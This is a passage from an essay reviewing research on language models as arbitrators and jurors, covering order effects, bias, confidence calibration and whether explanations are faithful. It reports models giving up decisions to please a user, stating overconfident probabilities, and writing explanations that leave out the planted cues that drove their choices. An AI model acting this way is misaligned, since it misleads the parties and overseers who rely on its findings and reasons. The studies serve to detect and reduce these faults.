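GPT-5 nano probably looks the most independent in the first column only because it was bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Reversing the order changed most of its results, and a single argument for the other side usually changed its decision. Gemini was hard to sway in every test, which suggests it was forming its own view.

Some of the changes after a reversal are probably random. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two of its answers to the same question would differ in somewhere between 8% and 15% of cases. Its answers changed in 11% of cases after the reversal, which is within that range. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which accounts for differences in at most 6% of cases, so the order probably affected it. This comparison assumes that reading arguments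 doesn't by itself make a model less consistent. As an easy precaution, a designer could run every case in both orders and have a human review any case where the result changes.

Claude rarely changed its decision when it read the facts and an opposing argument without seeing its earlier decision. When the conversation included that decision and a user then argued against it, Claude changed its decision more than half the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An AI arbitrator would risk the same problem if it showed one party its provisional finding and invited objections. The American Arbitration Association's tool could also have this problem when the human arbitrator gives feedback on the AI's analysis.

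Legal substance helped persuade the judges, though style or something else may have too. When the same advocate argued against itself, the version that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed with the model judges that GPT-5.1 was the best advocate, but the model judges ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human experts are not a very reliable standard here.

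These disputes were about law, and both advocates worked from the same agreed facts. Suttle and Lillis also chose cases with no clearly right answer, where advocacy should matter most. Advocacy may matter less in a factual dispute, such as who started a fire, or it may matter more if an advocate can make a gap in the evidence sound unimportant. The larger commercial models were generally steadier than the small ones, so newer models may do better still. No one knows how human judges would score on the same test.

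### Defendants' statements and first impressions

In a criminal trial, the defendant may be the main source of the rival account. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how much the defendant's statement changes a model's verdict. Wu's benchmark, JuryBench, has 500 invented American cases, written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. In one, a woman who stabbed her partner during a fight says she feared for her life and her child's. Twenty models played jurors with a range of political views and decided the cases with and without the statement, making 432,000 decisions. Verdicts were scored from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

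The statement left 68–86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, became harsher in 14% of its decisions and more lenient in 8%. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, became harsher in 5% and more lenient in 15%. The average change was at most about 0.6 points on the 15-point scale.

Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research suggesting that most human jurors stick to their first impression of a case. The experiment doesn't really test whether models do the same, because they decided separately with and without the statement and so had no earlier verdict to stick to. An unchanged verdict may only mean that the statement added nothing relevant, which is likely for a statement written largely to win sympathy.

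A harsher verdict after a defendant's statement isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the statement can contain an admission. One simulated juror who switched to guilty in a bribery case cited the defendant's admission. Other reasons were worse, such as that a defendant's privileged position and manner didn't evoke sympathy. Verdicts also tended to be more favourable after the statement when the juror's politics matched the defendant's background. But the models had been told to play people with those politics, so this doesn't show that they would favour anyone as neutral arbitrators.

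In an earlier experiment without such roles, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. How sympathetic the defendant seemed influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. JuryBench covers much newer models, including GPT-5.5, but its results are hard to extend to later models because even closely related ones reacted differently. The statement made GPT-5 Mini more lenient on average and GPT-5.4 Nano harsher.

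### Models as mock jurors

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat a mock-jury experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run with people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model gave 768 responses, each with a probability of guilt and a verdict.

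The models convicted 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people, although the models gave a higher average probability of guilt (64% against 59%). This suggests that they required a higher probability before convicting. Their probabilities also varied less, with standard deviations ranging from about 3 points for Claude to 12 for o1-preview, compared with 22 to 32 for people.

Having five accusers multiplied the odds of conviction by 18, by far the largest effect. Sun and colleagues call the underlying inference a logical fallacy, which seems too strong because independent accusations support one another under either norm, even where courts exclude them as unfair. The other effects are harder to defend. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for a white defendant as for a black one, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. The reasoning model was no less biased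 than the others.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts at once, identical except for one factor, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty and how likely each was. Claude mostly refused to choose, but o1-preview always chose the landscaper over the dentist, even though the models had rated the dentist slightly more likely to be guilty when they judged the transcripts separately. So asking for a comparison can reverse a preference that appears in separate ratings. However, the models were comparing two defendants in two versions of a case, whereas a court has to compare two explanations of the same evidence.

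Such studies often treat human jurors as the benchmark. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to reproduce how real jurors interpreted evidence in mock trials with redacted confessions. This is a problem for lawyers who want to rehearse a case with simulated jurors, but it matters less for an AI fact-finder, which should be accurate whether or not it resembles a jury. Invented trials like the one Sun and colleagues used have no known right answer, so researchers can use them to detect bias but not to measure accuracy.

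### One model, two instructions

The most useful experiment for choosing between the norms would give one model the same evidence twice, telling it once to compare the accounts and once to assign them probabilities. No such study seems to have appeared. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes fairly close. One of its prompts asks for the best answer on the given evidence, with its probability, and another asks only for the best answer. Neither asks the model to compare explanations.

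Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the juror in a repeat of an experiment by Garrett and colleagues, reported in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*. Every response gave both a verdict and a probability. In the case GPT-4o judged, a masked man fires a shot during an attempted shop robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a handgun, and an expert compares it with the bullet from the shot. The researchers varied the wording of the expert's conclusion (seven versions), whether a defence lawyer cross-examined the expert, and whether GPT-4o first received a government science report critical of such evidence. They ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, for 5,600 responses.

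GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of its responses, compared with about 50% for the human jurors, and gave an average probability of 57% that the defendant fired the gun. Pompedda and colleagues see the low rate as a possible sign that the model applied the reasonable doubt standard correctly. But their counts show that at least 520 of the 525 guilty verdicts came from the quarter of responses with neither cross-examination nor the report. The third column of figures below, worked out from those counts, covers that quarter alone:

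| Expert's conclusion | Average probability, all responses | Guilty, all responses | Guilty, no cross-examination or report | Guilty, human jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 40% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Gun cannot be excluded | 51% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Markings consistent, "complete agreement" | 59% | 6% | 24% | 55% |
| Match, "more likely than not" | 61% | 10% | 38% | 60% |
| Match | 62% | 12% | 49% | 61% |
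| Match, "ballistic certainty" | 61% | 19% | 73% | 55% |
| Match, Justice Department wording | 63% | 19% | 76% | 62% |

When nobody challenged the expert, GPT-4o convicted in about 52% of the responses with one of the last five conclusions, not far below the human average of 59%, so it was not especially reluctant to convict. It was very sensitive to criticism of the evidence but seldom acted on the same weaknesses unless someone pointed them out. This may be partly because it didn't know about them. Without the report, GPT-4o did no better than chance on true-or-false questions about the report's contents. A newer model may know more about forensic science. If it doesn't, a defendant whose lawyer misses the problem could lose a case that a better lawyer would have won.

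The probabilities rise in a sensible order, but their values are hard to justify. If an inconclusive test is no evidence either way, GPT-4o's probability without firearm evidence is 40%, which is already high for a man whom police found with a common type of gun. A plain match raises it to only 62%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. According to the report, examiners might wrongly declare a match in as many as 1 in 46 cases. Even at that rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 46 if examiners never missed a true match, and the probability would rise to about 97%. GPT-4o seems to have started with too high a probability and raised it far too little after the match, though these averages include the responses in which a lawyer attacked the expert.

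The model's verdicts correlated with its probabilities at 0.59. "Ballistic certainty" led to almost twice as many convictions as "more likely than not", although the average probability was the same. The confident wording may have affected the verdict directly. Alternatively, more of the probabilities may have passed a high threshold for conviction, since they were more spread out for "ballistic certainty". The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

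This case can't show how an instruction to compare accounts would have changed the result. The verdict question used the reasonable doubt standard, and the materials contained no opening or closing statements in which the defence could offer its own story. GPT-4o also gave both answers in the same response, so either could have influenced the other. A proper test would give the two instructions in separate conversations and use cases with known answers, some with a third possible cause, as in the warehouse fire. It would also need to vary the order and quality of the parties' arguments, because an instruction that worked only when the lawyers were evenly matched would be of little use in court.

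## Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right

A probability in a draft award is useful only if findings with that probability turn out to be true about that often. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of its answers are right when it gives a probability of 70%. A single case can't establish this. Even if we knew whether the man whose gun matched the bullet fired the shot, we couldn't tell whether GPT-4o's 62% was a good figure. Researchers therefore compare a model's *stated confidence*, the probability it gives in words or figures that its own answer is right, with its results on many questions whose answers they know.

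### Measuring calibration

Suppose an AI fact-finder makes 100 findings, states a confidence of 0.9 in each, and gets 80 right. A user who takes the 0.9 literally expects 10 errors and gets 20.

The most common measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as everything from 0.8 to 0.9, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

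calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

In the example every answer falls in the same bin, so the error is 0.10.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The 80 right findings contribute 0.01 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 17 and a score of 0.17. If the model had said 0.8 every time, the score would have been 0.16, the best possible with a single figure. The difference is only 0.01, even though the user got twice as many errors as expected, so small differences in Brier scores can matter.

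A model that always said 0.8 would have a calibration error of zero here, but its confidence would not help find the 20 mistakes. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calibration is different from probabilistic consistency. If the fact-finder in the example gave 0.1 to the opposite of each finding, its probabilities would always add up to 1 and nobody could build a Dutch book against it, but it would still be wrong twice as often as those probabilities imply.

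*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives an example of how calculation can make calibration worse. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of the cases, the court had found that the state violated someone's rights. When the models gave one overall probability of a violation, their calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21. The models also scored each paragraph of the facts separately, and software combined those scores using Bayes' theorem and a second method for merging evidence. This raised the error to about 0.46 for both models. Averaging the same scores kept the error at 0.16 or below.

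Saka blames the prior, because the formula used 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases, on a sample where the share was 50%. The same figure enters every likelihood ratio, so a paragraph with an apparently neutral score of 0.5 divides the odds of a violation by about nine, and a typical case has 20 or more paragraphs.

### How far confidence and accuracy differ

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions ranging from trivia to logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

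To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth, and the researchers compared this with the correct probability from official life tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than it should have. For a margin of one year, their confidence averaged 34% when the correct probability was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, it was 81% when the correct probability was 92%.

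This pattern is a problem for arbitration because the disputes that reach a decision are probably harder than average. Parties often settle when the evidence clearly favours one side.

Two experiments on newer models suggest that the size and even the direction of the error depend on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, each of which required them to link several facts. The models saw either the relevant documents alone or a whole folder that also contained irrelevant ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had models match three short exam answers to their authors, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The table shows two of the three models that took part in both experiments:

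| | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: confidence | Claude Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents only | 98% | 83% | 92% | 89% |
| Whole folder | 98% | 79% | 88% | 81% |
| Matching authors | 64% | 63% | 67% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was far too confident about the documents but not, on average, about the authors. Fable 5's stated confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on the documents but much too low on the authors. For both models, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened when the folder contained irrelevant material.

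These are small experiments. Sánchez's scoring program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gaps on the documents are probably smaller. Lee used only three texts and picked them because the teenager's text sounded like an adult's. An average can also hide a problem. In Lee's experiment, five of the six models weren't right more often when they were more confident.

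Still, the results suggest that a user probably could not correct a model's confidence by subtracting a fixed number of points. Results on programming tasks suggest the same. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own work by an average of 20 percentage points, while the newer Opus 5 typically underrated its work by more than 10.

A legal test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) is more worrying because it resembles the case of the sunken ship, where a judge chose between two bad explanations. GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding (the rule a case establishes) from a list, or abstain. When the list contained no correct holding, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 in those picks. A model's high confidence may therefore mean only that an account is better than the alternatives it was given.

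### Post-training and a model's trust in its own answers

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. The average calibration error, measured from the probabilities the models assigned internally to each option, was 0.06 before post-training and 0.22 after it in the usual chat format. Most of the increase came from the training and a little from the format.

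Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root of the problem. That explanation fits the models' internal probabilities better than their stated confidence, which was already poor before post-training. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option, the average error was about 0.39 before post-training, which raised it to 0.61.

The researchers then showed each model a question with one of the possible answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Only one of the four options could be right, yet the models' confidence in all four added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be their own, and to between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in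 answers that appeared to be its own, by 8 to 22 points.

A model may overrate its finding until someone objects and then abandon it too easily, so overconfidence is compatible with Suttle and Lillis's result that Claude often gave up its decision when a user argued against it. An arbitral institution could reduce the overconfidence by asking for the confidence figure in a new conversation that presents the draft finding as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend a similar method, which requires no retraining.

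Models may also have better information about their reliability than they state. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers fitted a simple statistical detector to the internal activity of reasoning models, and its estimates were well calibrated when the models' stated confidence was too high. Training Qwen3-14B to state confidence levels based on the detector's estimates cut its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of questions used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises because a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how committed it is to an answer. If so, a 0.9 in a draft award would mostly indicate that the system was unlikely to withdraw the finding.

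### Reasoning before answering

Two studies from 2025 suggested that thinking for longer makes models more overconfident. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions in 57 subjects, once with an immediate answer and once with step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning raised confidence in all seven, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error increased in five of the models but fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On the questions where reasoning didn't change the answer, calibration error increased in all seven.

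Fu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its final answer. After a paragraph that ends by favouring option C, the letter C will almost certainly follow, so this probability partly measures whether the answer matches what the model has just written. Michael and colleagues had the same problem with their own data and used stated confidence instead.

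The other study, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), had models read statements from international climate reports and guess whether the scientists had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. The more Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to think, the more it overestimated the scientists' confidence. The best model without a search tool matched 48.7% of the labels, and the best with one matched 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That may well be true, but the reports print the label directly after each statement, so a search could have found the answer. The task also tests how well a model judges the experts' confidence, rather than how well it knows how often it is right itself.

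By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than others and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Michael and colleagues found the same advantage on the question about age at death. The five reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the correct probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

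Results for 2026 models mostly agree with this. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it with step-by-step reasoning, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. Their calibration errors before and after were:

| | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.483 → 0.286 |
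| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.341 → 0.472 |

The exception is Claude on the logic puzzles. The second question identified the answer as the model's own, which may have inflated Claude's confidence, but GPT-5.4 improved with the same wording.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so some extra reasoning helped and more of it didn't. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so part of the gain may be accuracy.

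The older finding still seems to hold for internal probabilities. *ThinkJev* (2026) tested recent open models and found that raw confidence rose faster than accuracy as a model thought longer. For stated confidence, the 2025 warning no longer holds as a general rule, though Claude's results on logic puzzles are a reason to test each system on the type of problem it will face.

### Rescaling confidence across rival answers

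One method of correcting a model's stated confidence is relevant to the dispute between the two norms because it compares rival claims to get a better probability. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) starts from the observation that a model tends to rate any claim it is shown as likely true when it has little information about the subject. In the paper's example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

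The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates several rival answers.
3. In separate conversations, it states its confidence in the original answer and in each rival.
4. A small language model checks which of the answers really contradict each other, so that two versions of the same answer don't count twice.
5. Software divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, unless the total is below 1.

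For the actor, 0.6 becomes 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The exception in the last step matters because a low total may mean the true answer isn't on the list. A model that gave 0.1 to the submarine and 0.05 to ordinary wear would keep its 0.1, whereas dividing by the total of 0.15 would have raised it to 0.67.

The full method, called DINCO, also asks the question several times, records how often the model gives the same answer, and averages that share with the rescaled confidence. The calibration errors were:

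| | GPT-4.1, hard questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard questions | Qwen3-8B, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.547 | 0.409 | 0.240 |
| Rescaled | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.171 |
| Full method | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.097 |

These figures measure confidence as the probability that the model assigned internally to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Many commercial systems don't reveal such probabilities. When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence as a percentage in text, the full method had an error of 0.161 and an AUROC of only 0.605. The model's average confidence was much closer to its accuracy, but its stated percentages were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

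It is essential to ask about each answer in a separate conversation. When GPT-4.1 listed several answers with their probabilities in one response, its error was 0.338, about twice as high as with rescaling. A model that sees all the rival answers together can make their probabilities add up to 100%, which hides how much probability it would give each one on its own. When the answers are rated separately, the total tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong. Keeping related questions in one conversation prevents most contradictions but loses this warning sign. A designer could ask separately first, record the total, and then make the probabilities consistent.

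In the warehouse case, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.7 to the owner, 0.5 to the wiring and 0.3 to a stranger in separate conversations. The insurer wins if only the first figure is considered. But the three figures total 1.5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, so the insurer loses. If the stranger were left out, the owner's rescaled figure would be 0.58 and the insurer would win again, because rescaling can't account for an explanation that is missing from the list.

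It also assumes that the model's credulity inflates its confidence in every rival claim by about the same factor. That is plausible for two birth years but less so for two parties' accounts, since a skilled advocate can make one account much easier to believe. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested short factual questions and biographies, where the model relied on its memory and had no conflicting evidence to weigh.

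Their results give some support to both sides. Allen and Pardo have long argued that the strength of an account depends on its rivals, and here probabilities improved once the method took competing answers into account. But the method compares degrees of confidence, not how simple the answers are or how much they explain, and its output is still a probability.

### Thresholds, rankings and the missing truth

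A probability threshold controls errors only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a criminal court counts a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.91. If the court relied on a system as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol was about the documents, nearly every finding of guilt would pass the threshold, and about one in six would be wrong.

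If findings stated at 0.98 confidence are known to be right 83% of the time, software can correct the bias by replacing 0.98 with 0.83. Saka removed nearly all of the calibration error in the combined court predictions with a one-parameter adjustment of this kind. In *Commit or Abstain?*, ignoring answers with confidence below 0.90 greatly reduced GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks. But both corrections depended on cases with known answers, and the table of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 suggests that a correction fitted to one type of case may fail on another.

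A system that only ranks accounts states no confidence, so it cannot be overconfident or underconfident. This is an advantage of relative plausibility, but the losing party cannot tell from a bare ranking how often such findings are mistaken. Someone could find out by counting how often the preferred account is true, with separate counts for accounts that the system rates "slightly better" and "clearly better". Courts would need to know this before using "clearly better" as a standard of proof. These counts would test the calibration of verbal ratings and, like the test for numerical probabilities, would require cases in which the true account is known.

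Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy requires known correct answers, which trials seldom provide. Saka counted a prediction as right if it agreed with the court, so a model that shared the court's mistakes would have scored well. Later DNA tests or confessions reveal the truth in some criminal cases, but these are unusual. Researchers can invent disputes and decide what really happened, but a model that is calibrated on those may not be calibrated on real ones.

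Checking a stated confidence of 0.9 to within about 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% margin of error, takes only about 140 findings at that level. The American Arbitration Association trained its tool on more than 1,500 past awards. That would probably be enough, but nobody knows which of those awards got the facts right.

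## Whether the explanation a model gives is the reason for its finding

Suppose an AI arbitrator finds that the owner burned down the warehouse and gives the accelerant traces as its reason. The argument may be sound, but the model may have reached its finding for another reason, such as the insurer's submission coming first. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's explanation describes what determined its answer. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the finding is correct.

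Relative plausibility seems to depend on faithfulness more than its rival does, because the comparison of accounts justifies the finding. If the model picked an account first and wrote the comparison afterwards, the finding doesn't rest on the reason given in the award. A defender could answer that judges sometimes decide on a hunch too, and that written reasons count if they survive scrutiny, wherever the hunch came from. That defence works only if good reasons are hard to write for a bad finding, and the models that Dalal and colleagues tested often wrote valid arguments for wrong answers.

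A system that computes probabilities can mislead in the same way. It might first settle on a posterior near one half, then report a likelihood ratio of 8 for the traces because that ratio fits. If ordinary software does the multiplication, the posterior will follow from the inputs, but the model still chooses the inputs. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, raise a similar objection to methods that make a model write its reasoning as a program. Something absent from the program can influence which program the model writes.

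### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from earlier work by Katie Matton and others. GPT-3.5 had to say which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a man of 54, intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the younger candidate, the woman, 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and often cited age, but never cited sex.

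Each explanation is convincing on its own. The deciding factor given is the younger candidate's problem-solving in one version and the older candidate's life experience in the other. Only someone who sees both versions can tell that the candidates' sex influenced the choice.

Luo and colleagues call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that didn't. The nurse explanations are certainly incomplete. An award would be unsound if it cited the accelerant traces when they hadn't influenced the finding.

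### Planting a cue and looking for it in the explanation

One way to test whether an explanation is incomplete is to add something that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether it does and whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that judged writing. The models read two answers to a factual question, or two short stories, then chose the better one and gave a reason. The researchers gave each text an invented label about its date or author, then swapped the labels. A judge that considered only the writing would make the same choice both times.

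The table gives the results for stories. "Shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the first story when the labels changed places. "Mentioned" is the share of all explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | Written in 2025 or 1950: shift | Mentioned | Educated or uneducated author: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
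| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A faithful judge would mention the label only when it affected the choice, so the rate of mentions need not be near 100%. But the date changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice in at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, and the model never mentioned it.

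Two of the models mentioned the date more often when explaining factual answers, Gemma in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%. The date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Both also often mentioned the author's race, which had almost no effect on their choices. If they gave race as a reason, those explanations were unsound. Labels giving the author's sex had no consistent effect on any model, and no explanation mentioned them.

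The prompt may explain some of these omissions, since a question about why the chosen text was better invites a list of merits rather than a report of what influenced the choice. Some of the labels might also be legitimate evidence. A recent answer to a scientific question is more likely to be up to date, and a court may prefer a qualified expert to an unqualified one. But a judge who relies on a witness's qualifications should say so, because the other side may want to dispute them.

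Small models from 2026 have the same fault as these older ones. Luo and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the hint 23% of the time and Gemma 4 12B did so 12% of the time, after a correction for chance. The researchers then told the models to ignore the user's opinion. When a hint still changed the answer, acknowledgement fell to 2% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. Telling an AI fact-finder to disregard inadmissible evidence may therefore hide whatever influence the evidence still has.

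Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests work only on models that follow the cue, which the best models do less and less often. A model that ignores every planted label has passed a test of impartiality, but its explanations may still be unfaithful about the things that do influence it. In a real dispute these could be subtle, such as the skill of one party's advocate, which changed many decisions in Suttle and Lillis's experiments.

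### Rationalization in model judges

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether models' explanations shift to fit a label even when the verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no real difference in quality. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarizing program, then showed the labels correctly, reversed them, or replaced them with a meaningless badge.

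The models rewrote their explanations heavily when the labels changed, even when they kept the same verdict. The paper reports an average change of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to take literally, because under the paper's formula it would mean the old and new explanations were almost opposite in meaning. Rewriting also doesn't prove rationalization, since any change to a prompt can alter the wording of the reply. On a more specific measure, the new explanation used language that suited the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral 7B, 25–35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and no more than about 10% for the other three models. The evidence that explanations follow the label is therefore strong for only two of the five models.

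The experiment with remedies is more useful for designing a fact-finder. Tapwal and colleagues tried telling the models to judge by four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They also tried a stricter procedure with three steps:

1. The model writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are final. The model scores each summary from the notes alone.
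3. The scores determine the ranking, and the justification may refer only to the notes.

The researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. A judge given only the criteria echoed this cue in 48–70% of its explanations, for example by praising padding as detail. That was worse than a judge with no special instructions, at 30–67%, while the strict procedure brought the rate down to 15–26%. A list of criteria may give a model more vocabulary for defending a choice it has already made. Relative plausibility supplies such a list, including simplicity, coverage and fit with background knowledge, so telling a model to apply it wouldn't by itself make the comparison genuine.

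In another test, the models gave a verdict under reversed labels and then learned the true ones. Models without the strict procedure changed their verdicts 75–85% of the time, compared with 5–22% for models that used it. Part of the improvement comes from ties, which the strict procedure produced for 82–94% of the paraphrased pairs when no labels were shown. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, and courts use the burden of proof to decide such cases. The study gives no margins of error and covers only summaries, but the procedure would be easy to adapt. An AI arbitrator could record what each exhibit supports, with quotations, before it compares the parties' accounts.

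### Taking the accelerant out of the warehouse case

A cue test adds something irrelevant, while the opposite test removes the evidence cited in the model's explanation. The table uses the original invented figures to show how the probabilities in the warehouse case should change when one item is missing.

| Evidence removed | Owner | Wiring | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
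| Accelerant traces | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Wiring complaint | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Phone location | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Suppose a system chooses the best of the three accounts, attributes the fire to the owner, and gives the accelerant traces as the reason. If the traces are removed from the evidence, the wiring account no longer has to assume that there were flammable goods in the warehouse, and it becomes by far the best explanation. The system should then switch from the owner to the wiring. If it doesn't, something other than the traces probably determined its choice.

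When a system uses a threshold of one half, a tester has to compare the probabilities as well as the verdicts. The insurer loses at 0.47 and also at 0.14, so a tester who looked only at who won would conclude that the traces didn't matter. Under this norm the complaint decides the case, because without it the owner's probability rises to 0.60 and the insurer wins.

Removing the traces is also different from telling the model that investigators looked for accelerant and found none. On the same figures, a negative result would lower the owner's probability to 0.04. The tester must delete the traces from the parties' arguments as well as the exhibits, or they will still be in the model's input.

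The test can wrongly reject an accurate explanation when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a camera also filmed the owner carrying petrol into the building, and that such footage is 50 times as probable if the owner is guilty as under either other account. The owner's probability is 0.98 with the traces and 0.89 without them. The finding stays the same, even though the traces were part of the case. Removing both the footage and the traces would show that they mattered.

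A true explanation can also mislead when a decision has redundant grounds. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds this problem in explanations of refused requests. The model may correctly name one ground for a refusal without indicating that there is another, so the applicant fixes the first and is refused again. An insurer that lost an arbitration could similarly be misled about what evidence it had lacked.

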